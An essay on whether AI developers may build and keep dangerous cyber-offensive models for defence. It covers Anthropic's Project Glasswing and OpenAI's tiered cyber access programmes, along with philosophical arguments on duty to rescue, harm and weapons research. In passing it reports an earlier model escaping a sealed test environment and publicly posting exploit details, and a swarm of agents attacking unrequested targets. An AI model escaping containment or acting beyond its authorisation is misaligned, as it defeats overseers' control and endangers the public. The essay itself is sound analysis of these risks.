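# Whether AI Developers May Hold Dangerous Capabilities for Defence

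## What it means to hold a dangerous AI capability for defence

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause grave harm if someone misused it or if the system got out of control. A developer holds such a capability when it builds or keeps a system that has it, whether or not anyone outside the developer may use the system. The leading example since April 2026 comes from computer security. The newest AI models can search software for flaws and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack, with little or no human help. Intruders can use this ability to break into systems, and engineers can use it to find flaws to fix.

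The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have built models of this kind, limited who may use them, and said they did so to protect the public. Whether that reason is good enough is a moral question, and it is hard to answer while "holding for defence" refers to several acts and aims at once.

### Five acts

A developer can create a dangerous capability, keep it, use it in-house, share it with chosen users, or release it to the public.

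A developer can create a dangerous capability without intending to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically to get better at finding zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) and developing chains of exploits, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A developer that created the capability unintentionally may deserve less blame for its existence, but it faces the same decision about what to do with it.

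Keeping the model carries a risk even when nobody runs it, because someone could steal a copy; deleting it would end that risk. Using it in-house adds the risk that the model itself misbehaves. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that, during Anthropic's internal use, an earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. No outside user was involved. Sharing the model with partners adds risks from their staff and computers. Such sharing is usually called restricted access, meaning that only vetted people or organisations may use the capability.

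A developer can release a model in two ways. It can publish an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, run and alter, but it cannot then recall the model. Or it can offer the model as a service with safeguards, which are measures that stop a system from being used for harm or from acting harmfully itself. The public can then use the model, but as long as the safeguards work, only chosen users can use the dangerous capability. One product can therefore involve both sharing and release.

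Training a dangerous model, disclosing what it finds and giving partners access to it each need a separate justification. Someone who thinks Anthropic should never have trained Mythos Preview can still think the company ought to tell software makers about the flaws the model found. Someone who approves of the training may still object to giving a fiftieth partner access.

### Four purposes

The word "defence" is just as loose. Its plainest meaning here is that the holder looks for flaws before an attacker finds them and helps to repair them. Both companies led their announcements with this aim.

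A holder may also want to study a threat, much as a laboratory keeps a virus to develop a test for it. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from the project. It also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos Preview to everyone.

Some holders want to stay at the front of the field to influence it. Anthropic invited other developers to help "set the standards for the industry", and a company without a leading model would have had less standing to issue that invitation. Finally, deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to respond in kind, as states do with nuclear weapons. Anthropic threatened nobody, but it did argue that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". That is a claim about the balance of power between states, and it could be read as an appeal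 to influence or to deterrence.

These aims require different actions and last for different lengths of time. Repair requires telling the people who maintain a piece of software about its flaws, and the work on any given body of code can end. Study can mostly stay inside the laboratory. A developer that seeks influence has to keep building more capable systems for as long as its rivals do. Deterrence works only if others know of the capability and believe that the holder might use it, so a developer that relies on it has no set date for giving the capability up. A company that justifies holding a capability by the repairs it makes possible, and later keeps it for influence, needs a new argument.

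### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, received access. The others were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to scan their own and open-source code.

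Anthropic reasoned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders therefore had to begin at once. The programme offered them a head start, meaning time with a capability before attackers get an equivalent one. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Restricted access was a commercial product as well as a protective measure from the start, because once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

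On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They extended the programme to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. By the time of the expansion, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, which would end the partners' head start.

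In the same post, Anthropic wrote that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it announced the general release, with safeguards, of Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described as a version of the Mythos class. The two statements are compatible if the safeguards block Fable 5's cyber capability and leave only its other capabilities available, but a week gave outsiders little time to judge whether they do. That month the US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and to its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5.

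In August Anthropic expanded access again, opening the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders. It also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October it launched three tiers of access under an expanded *Cyber Verification Program* and moved the existing Glasswing members to the highest tier.

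Individuals can apply for the lowest tier with a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Those accepted get models of the class that only about fifty organisations could use in April, though with tighter safeguards than in the higher tiers. Anthropic and the US government together review each application for the top tier. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and damage to the physical world, among other things. It generally requires users to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies.

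### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI began with more users and less formality. In December 2025 it was already preparing a trusted access programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computers, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

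On 14 April 2026, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse fewer security requests, to the highest tiers of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The Standard reported OpenAI as saying that the programme included thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and that the company thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". A representative told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) also reported that only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers would get the model at first. OpenAI was therefore also choosing who got access, though from a longer list than Glasswing's and by criteria that it hoped to make more objective.

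The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described a shift from restricting what a model will answer to verifying who is asking, as OpenAI gave more users access. Users in the top tier might have to let OpenAI keep records of their use.

In May OpenAI gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) judged it roughly equal to Mythos. The preview came one month into Anthropic's head start, although GPT-5.5-Cyber was also restricted. In June OpenAI released a more permissive version, again only to vetted firms and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

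On 10 August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer layer of safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting round a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. By the company's own measure, nearly all the added danger comes from the Red tier, because OpenAI trained a model to comply. The company acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, but argued that defenders needed them.

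OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its next general model, first to business users in Daybreak on 3 September, and planned a more guarded version for paying ChatGPT customers, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026). On 5 November the company announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cyber capability under its own risk policy, a step above the "High" of GPT-5.6-Cyber, and offers it only to selected Daybreak Red customers, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The company is also committing $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for defenders with little money. Its *Daybreak* page lists local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among those eligible.

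The two companies' approaches have thus become more similar. Anthropic began with a short list of large organisations but now takes applications from individuals. OpenAI now hand-picks the customers for its strongest model, although it had objected to deciding centrally who gets access.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check; no default cap on an organisation's users |
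| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users; background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, validating patches | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, monitoring, legal attestations |
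| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit validation, advanced vulnerability research | Organisations and individuals | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers only |

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had withheld a model once before, in February 2019, when it declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. In May it began releasing successively larger versions, and in November it published the full model. The Decoder reports that the feared harms had not appeared by then, probably in part because alternatives already existed. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that the staged release had done little good because the model was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent.

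The GPT-2 case supports a narrower claim than the one people now cite it to prove, that developers raise false alarms. OpenAI was guessing at a danger in 2019, whereas Anthropic could point in 2026 to flaws that software makers had confirmed and patched. OpenAI also eventually released all of GPT-2 to the public, while Anthropic has kept Mythos-class cyber capabilities behind verification even as the number of users has grown.

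### The moral terms

A protective duty is a moral duty to prevent harm to others, which is different from the duty not to cause harm. For example, a tenant who smells gas on the stairs ought to call the emergency line even though he didn't cause the leak.

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm. A tenant who stores cans of petrol in a shared cellar imposes a risk on his neighbours even if nothing catches fire. The neighbours are third parties, or outsiders, meaning people who are exposed to the risks of a holding but neither run it nor agreed to it. For the AI programmes, the third parties are nearly everyone who depends on a bank, a hospital or a power grid.

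Necessity requires that no less dangerous means would achieve the same protection. A householder who burns a wasps' nest out of the roof does not meet this condition if a pest controller could have removed the nest.

Proportionality requires that the harm risked not be excessive compared with the harm prevented. An ambulance driver may run a red light for a patient whose heart has stopped, but not for one with a sprained wrist. This condition is separate from necessity, because running the light for the sprained wrist might be necessary to arrive by six o'clock and still be wrong.

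People who accept all these terms divide into four camps over the AI cases. Defenders of holding dangerous capabilities say that a developer able to protect others from grave attacks has a duty to do so, and that this duty justifies building and keeping the means. Their firmest opponents say that nobody should make or keep the means of mass harm, whatever good they intend to do with them. Others think a developer may hold a dangerous capability only if it can justify the risk to each person it endangers, including those who gain least from the protection. Some critics object mainly to who decides. They think a private company, even one that would choose well, should not make a choice that exposes the public to such danger.

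## The case for holding: a duty to protect

People who defend holding a dangerous capability expect that attackers will soon get AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws, whatever any one company decides. If they are right, a developer that refuses to build such a system, or deletes the one it has, leaves the people under attack with less help and doesn't prevent the attacks.

### The argument in steps

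The reasoning in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements comes down to five steps:

1. Attackers will soon have AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws, whatever any one developer does.
2. Defenders who get such a system earlier can find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would have used.
3. A particular developer has such a system, or can build one, and can put it to work for defenders at a reasonable cost.
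4. Anyone who can prevent grave harm at a reasonable cost, without wronging others along the way, may do so and sometimes must.
5. So the developer may hold the system, and perhaps must.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives the bluntest forecast, that AI with advanced hacking skills will "almost certainly" become available around the world. The company considers it an open question whether democratic societies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defence. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* likewise expected many providers to offer such models soon, some of them open-weight. One reason to believe this is that hacking skill seems to come with coding skill, which every developer wants to sell, so a rival that cares only about selling a coding assistant may still end up with the dangerous capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote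 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) denies that anything about the AI future is inevitable. He argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology make money, and that the present race results from a few companies competing without it. Amodei's own position has moved a little in this direction. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable, because if one company did not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on the industry to slow down and thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, though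 he still thought a full stop infeasible. The case for holding can rest on the weaker claim that nobody can prevent the capability permanently. But if developers acting together could delay it for a year or two, delay is an alternative to holding that the five steps omit.

The claim that defenders can use a lead has better support, at least for software. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had hit the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic reported it and the maintainers patched it. An attacker who later gets an equally good model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the patch.

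A head start protects people only if repairs reach them before it runs out, and many people won't have installed the patch by then. OpenAI's plan lists ageing systems and inconsistent patching among the weaknesses that attackers already exploit, and in June Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A hospital whose software nobody updates gains little when someone finds a flaw in it, and may end up worse off, because a published patch shows attackers where to look.

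The argument is much weaker in biology. Amodei himself wrote in January that expectations of defence there "should be limited", though he saw more hope in computer security. A pathogen spreads on its own, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across huge numbers of people. So a developer whose model could help someone build a pathogen cannot rely on the justification that works for software flaws. It needs a separate argument that holding that capability would protect anyone in time.

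### Why being able to help might create a duty

Even if every factual claim is true, defenders of holding need a moral principle to get from "the developer can help" to "the developer may, or must, hold dangerous capabilities". They can draw on several, and these don't all support the same conduct.

Most people accept a duty to rescue. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the standard example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, though it will ruin his clothes. Singer drew from this the demanding principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.

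A developer whose model can find flaws in hospital software is in much the same position as the man at the pond. If it has a duty to help, it can hardly claim that helping costs too much. Amodei reported that Anthropic already runs filters against biological weapons that make up close to 5% of the cost of serving some models. Karpf points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion.

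A man who wades into a pond to save a drowning child risks only his own clothes, but a developer that keeps an exploit-writing model puts other people's hospitals at risk, because the model could be stolen or the developer could lose control of it. A closer comparison is a man who can reach the pond in time only by driving across a playground. Whether he may do that depends on the danger to anyone on the playground as well as the child's need.

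The duty to rescue plainly requires a developer to tell software makers about the flaws its model has already found, because telling them privately takes little effort and carries little risk. It gives much less support to training such a model in the first place, because it doesn't require people to acquire the means of rescue in advance, such as by buying a boat in case a stranger falls into a lake.

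A second kind of duty falls on those who are especially able to help. When a passenger collapses on a plane, a doctor on board has a duty to respond that the other passengers don't have, because she knows what to do. OpenAI appeals to a similar duty when it says that private innovators have "an important responsibility" to help meet the cyber threat. Only a handful of companies have had models of this class, so for a while nobody else could do what they could.

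The doctor on the plane, however, has a licence that a professional body can take away, and a patient who is awake can usually refuse her help. AI developers have the rare skill but not the accountable professional role that normally comes with it. If they are right that many companies will have equivalent models within a year, their duty would also expire by then, because no single developer would be the only one able to help.

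Defence of others adds rather little to the case for holding, although it sounds like the most natural ground given how often the companies use the word "defenders". A bystander may use force against an attacker to protect the victim, and the usual explanation is that the attacker, by attacking, has lost his claim not to be harmed. Patching software harms no attacker, so it needs no such permission. The risk to outsiders does need justifying, and they have attacked nobody. A guard who may shoot at an armed robber may not shoot through a crowd to do it. Defence of others also brings strict conditions, because anyone who acts in defence must meet the tests of necessity and proportionality.

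The remaining ground for a duty to protect is the developer's own part in creating the danger. A lorry driver who spills oil on a bend has to warn the cars behind him and help clear the road, even if the spill was not his fault. He can't excuse himself by saying that it would make him late, and his duty is stronger than that of other motorists. Similarly, a developer whose research helped bring about AI hacking owes the public more than a bystander would. It has a duty, for instance, to pay for repairs and to warn software makers whose products it has no commercial reason to protect.

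This duty can also count against holding, since the obvious way for a developer to remove the hazard is to delete its model. But the flaws would remain in the software, and rivals would still develop their own models. Someone who owes repairs may keep the tools that the repairs require. That reason for keeping the model no longer applies once the repairs are finished or a safer tool would do the job.

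### Developing protection faster than danger

The companies' promise to give defenders access first echoes an older idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast and in what order technologies arrived. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while holding back the development of biological warfare agents.

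Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, took up the theme in a 2023 essay, *My Techno-Optimism*. He called his approach d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" could also stand for decentralisation or democracy. He asked whether each technology made attack or defence easier, and he particularly wanted tools that let people protect themselves without relying on a large central actor.

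An AI system that finds flaws and writes exploits helps both attackers and defenders. Bostrom thought that a development that advanced attack and defence equally was neutral for security, unless responsible actors made it, in which case it could help by increasing their lead. The reasoning behind Project Glasswing is similar, in that the model is dangerous in anyone's hands, but the order in which people get it can favour defence. Buterin's version fits restricted access less well, because a large central actor then decides who counts as a defender.

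Taking the principle seriously would also change what developers build. In *To defend against malicious AI*, the policy writer Ali Nouri (2025) complained that most of the companies' investment still went into making general-purpose models more capable. He wanted money for systems built only to protect. One would compare each order in a DNA-synthesis pipeline with a database of pathogen fragments. Another would learn a power grid's normal readings and flag abnormal ones before equipment was damaged. An attacker who stole either would gain far less than one who stole Mythos Preview. A developer that puts most of its effort into general capability, and then rushes to protect people from the results, is following only half of Bostrom's advice. Amodei's September call to slow capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" is closer to the other half.

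### Safety-minded developers at the frontier

The duties to rescue and repair mostly concern what a developer should do with a capability that exists. Anthropic gives a different argument for building frontier models at all. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have, the company calls this decision "a calculated bet". It believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

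The same thinking shaped version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that the company published in February (Anthropic, 2026). Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters. In its view, if one developer paused while the rest went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

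Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the term "Race to the Top" for the way a careful leader is supposed to improve other companies. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also notes that after Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, a White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they come from the person with most reason to believe in it and don't show how much safer the rivals became.

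Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also pointed to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead.

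That concession matters because if a company in second place can still raise standards, wanting to raise them doesn't justify doing whatever it takes to be first. The two halves of the bet are also in tension. If AI is coming regardless, Anthropic's choices have little effect on its rivals' progress, yet Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only if those rivals respond to what it does. These could both be true if rivals copy safety practices more readily than speed, but that needs evidence, and commercial pressure would suggest the opposite.

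### The stricter duty not to harm

Suppose that holding a dangerous capability would prevent a great deal of harm but would also put some outsiders at risk who would have been safer without it. Many philosophers think that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. On this view, a developer can't decide simply by comparing the harm prevented with the risk to outsiders.

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) gives the classic statement of the distinction between negative duties, to refrain from harming people, and positive duties, to bring them aid. In one of her examples, a hospital with a scarce drug may save five patients who need a fifth of it each rather than one who needs it all. In another, the hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a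 sixth, who cannot be moved. It must not make the gas, even though the numbers are the same and no one wants the sixth patient to die. The cases differ because making the gas would kill one person in order to aid five others, while either use of the drug is a way of giving aid.

A developer that keeps a dangerous model to protect hospitals and banks looks uncomfortably like Foot's hospital with the gas. The verdict can change if the duty not to cause harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it. Suppose keeping the model prevents 100 serious break-ins and causes 60. Someone who counts all break-ins equally would approve, but someone who thinks causing a break-in is twice as bad as failing to prevent one would count the 60 as 120 and object. The factor of two is only an illustration and doesn't come from Foot, but it shows why preventing more break-ins than the model causes may not be enough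 to justify keeping it.

Defenders of holding reply that the gas is certain to kill, whereas a well-guarded model may never hurt anybody, and that people routinely accept small risks from ambulances and chemical plants. This is a fair answer, but it makes the justification depend on how small the risk is, so a developer that relies on it has to show that its safeguards work.

Defenders can also point out that holding a model often protects the same people it puts at risk. Foot's sixth patient did not benefit from the gas, but a customer whose bank could be harmed by a stolen model may also be safer because the bank used that model to fix its systems. If holding the model lowers her total risk, she has little reason to complain. This argument is strong for customers of a bank with access to the model but weak for patients of a clinic that nobody has helped.

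A third answer is that any harm would be the work of a thief or a dishonest user, whom the developer had only failed to stop. That may reduce the developer's share of the blame, although someone who stores explosives can still be partly responsible when they are stolen. The answer doesn't apply when the model acts by itself, because then there is no thief or dishonest user to blame. In the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

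One reply uses Foot's own distinction. She also imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer only onto a track with five people or onto a track with one. She thought he was allowed to steer towards the one, because he will kill somebody either way and is choosing between two negative duties. A developer whose earlier work made hacking tools available to attackers could say that it is in the driver's position. It could argue that people will suffer from its earlier work if it does nothing, so repairing the damage is part of its duty not to harm. But to make this reply, the developer has to admit that its earlier work created the danger.

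### An emergency of the developer's own making

That admission raises the other main objection, that a developer can't justify a dangerous act by pointing to an emergency it helped create. Critics of the industry often have something like this in mind. Quartz remarked that *The Adolescence of Technology*, for all its warnings, also reads as "a positioning statement" from the head of a leading laboratory.

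A developer that has warned of a result can't call it an accident when its own model produces it. Anthropic wrote in June that its model continued a trend "we've been warning about for some time", so it can't excuse the model's abilities by saying it never set out to build a hacking tool. OpenAI has even less room for this defence, because it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for hacking.

A better answer is that the developer only partly created the emergency. Software makers wrote the flaws, some of them decades ago. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenAI's plan notes that criminals don't need the best models to do real damage. If other developers would have reached the same capability at nearly the same time, any one of them created even less of the emergency,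 though how much less depends on how close its rivals were.

Even someone who caused the whole emergency may be right to act in it. A man who carelessly starts a forest fire is responsible for it, but he should still burn a strip of his neighbour's field if that will stop the fire from reaching the village. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for US criminal law, takes a similar position. It lets people plead that they broke the law to avoid a greater evil. If they caused the situation through recklessness or negligence, they lose that defence against charges that require only recklessness or negligence, but they can still use it against more serious ones.

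By this reasoning, a developer that should never have trained its model may still be right to use it to repair software, but the repairs don't excuse the training. The developer should bear more of the cost of repair than an innocent helper would, which makes it harder to justify charging defenders for access once their free credits run out.

The emergency justification becomes weaker each time a developer uses it. The approaching fire justified burning the strip of field, but it doesn't justify lighting another fire. In June Anthropic predicted that Project Glasswing would "not be the last time" it faced such a challenge. When a company trains a still more capable model after learning what the last one could do, it has foreseen and chosen the emergency. To justify that model, it has to show that defenders will need it against threats from elsewhere, or fall back on the bet about who should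 be at the frontier.

### Permission and obligation

Talk of a duty to protect can suggest both that a developer may hold a dangerous capability and that it must, so the two claims are easy to confuse. Someone who is fit to crew a lifeboat may volunteer, but neighbours who stay ashore do no wrong. A developer may hold a dangerous capability only if doing so has a real prospect of protecting people, no safer means is available, and the developer is entitled to impose the resulting risk on outsiders. It is obliged to hold the capability only if, in addition, people have a claim on that particular developer's help and it would wrong them by refusing.

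The case for an obligation is strongest for acts that require the least effort and risk. A developer that knows of a serious flaw in a hospital system must tell whoever can fix it. If it already has a model that can find such flaws, and few others have one, it probably ought to use the model for repairs as long as it can do so safely. But this doesn't mean a company must train a new and more dangerous model. A laboratory that decided to work only on medical imaging would not breach a duty to banks, even if it had the talent to build the best hacking model in the world.

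Amodei's own position is that Anthropic is permitted to build AI. In November he wrote that Anthropic does so because he believes it is possible to do it safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A company strictly obliged to stay at the frontier could not so easily say this. Amodei leaves the judgement to Anthropic, but he accepts that danger could end the company's permission to build.

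Anyone who claims an obligation to protect people also commits to extending that protection beyond the first fifty partners. OpenAI says it aims to equip "as many legitimate defenders as possible", and Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Each new user extends the protection and adds another place from which the capability could leak. A developer that says it must protect everyone will find it harder to say when to stop adding users than one that merely has permission to hold, which can stop when the risk gets too high.

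## The case against making or keeping the means of mass harm

A developer that claims a duty to protect people assumes that a good purpose can justify a dangerous tool. John Forge, a philosopher of science at the University of Sydney, has argued against that assumption in the case of weapons for two decades. He objects to designing weapons, though he isn't a pacifist in the ordinary sense, since he accepts that people may sometimes fight to defend themselves. His examples are rifles, tanks and atomic bombs, but we can try applying much of his reasoning to AI.

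### Forge's argument

*No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (Forge, 2007) starts from a rule that almost everyone accepts, that harming people is wrong without a justification. Forge adds a "means principle", which says that nobody may knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm itself would be justified. The principle is meant to answer weapons designers who may say that they harm nobody because their work is doing calculations in a laboratory.

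Whether something counts as a means to harm depends on what its designer made it to do. Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, discuss Forge's three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose of an assault rifle is to kill or injure. Stopping a fight by pointing the rifle at someone is a derivative purpose, because the threat works only if the rifle can kill. Holding a flower in the barrel is a secondary purpose, unrelated to the design. Deterrence is a derivative purpose, so a designer can't provide it without making something that kills.

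The designer's next reply is that weapons prevent harm through defence and deterrence. Forge (2014), in *The Case Against Weapons Research*, calls this the standard justification and grants that it sometimes justifies supplying weapons. He thinks it was not wrong for Soviet factories to build T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. In his view, someone may supply a weapon when she has solid grounds for thinking it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but a designer can never have such grounds.

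No weapon is defensive by nature. A missile shield can protect a country from attack, but it would also help a country planning a first strike, because it could stop the missiles its victim fired back. A precise bomb lets a pilot hit a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, but also makes it easier to hit the hospital deliberately.

The other obstacle is that a design outlasts the situation that called for it. The Soviet Union used T-34 tanks to put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle to protect his country, and at least ten countries later made it. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By the time the American bomb was nearly finished, it was clear that Germany had none. Szilard and others urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an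 uninhabited island, but it dropped two on Japanese cities. One of the two designs remained in nuclear arsenals during the Cold War.

Forge concludes that a designer cannot know how people will use her work in later decades. She therefore cannot know that it will prevent as much harm as it causes, so she cannot justify providing it.

The last step has a gap. Forge first asks for good reason to believe that a design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, then for good reason to believe that it will have only justified uses, which is a much harder test. A design could serve a few murderers and still save more people than it killed. To derive a complete ban from the easier test, Forge has to claim that nobody can estimate the balance of harm prevented and caused. That is believable for a rifle that armies will copy for eighty years, but less so for something that has a short useful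 life or that its maker can withdraw.

### How the exceptions disappeared

Forge used to allow exceptions. In 2004 he thought engineers could work on a weapon if they had strong assurance that people would use it only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he advised young scientists to refuse such work in peacetime, but to accept it when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression. His chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013) still mentions "exceptional circumstances". His books *Designed to Kill* (2013) and *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019) allow no exceptions.

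His own examples point toward this conclusion. Szilard faced a real emergency, and the weapon's design still outlasted it. If the problem with weapons research is that its results outlast the emergency, an emergency can't excuse it.

In 2007 Forge also suggested a way round the problem, in which weapons scientists would form a collective, keep the patents on their work, and license it to the state only until the threat had passed. The state would then destroy the remaining weapons. A hosted AI model comes surprisingly close to this scheme, which Forge expected readers to call utopian. Anthropic's partners pay to use a model that the company keeps, and the company can withdraw their access. The two arrangements still differ, because a thief who copied the model would end the company's control, and because only Forge's scheme ends with destruction. A developer that wanted to rely on Forge's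 scheme would have to say in advance what would lead it to delete the model.

### Replies to Forge

The philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, who reviewed both of Forge's books, stresses in his review of the second that Forge considers weapons development neither permissible nor excusable. An impermissible act may still be excusable, for example if someone commits it under duress. Leveringhaus contrasts Forge with Hegel, who thought that people invented gunpowder because they needed it. Anyone who agrees with Hegel will doubt that a designer can prevent a weapon from being made by refusing to work on it, though she can still avoid taking part herself.

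Jai Galliott, who works on military ethics at the University of New South Wales, objects that cars kill people too, yet we regulate their design without forbidding it. Forge replies persuasively that a truck's primary purpose is to haul goods. A terrorist who drives one into a crowd is putting it to a secondary use, whereas a soldier who shoots someone with a Kalashnikov is using it as its designer intended.

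Galliott also finds the position too demanding, because it ignores degrees of responsibility on projects with many contributors. Forge replies that blame comes in degrees even if responsibility doesn't. This helps determine how harshly to judge a junior engineer, but not whether she may take the job.

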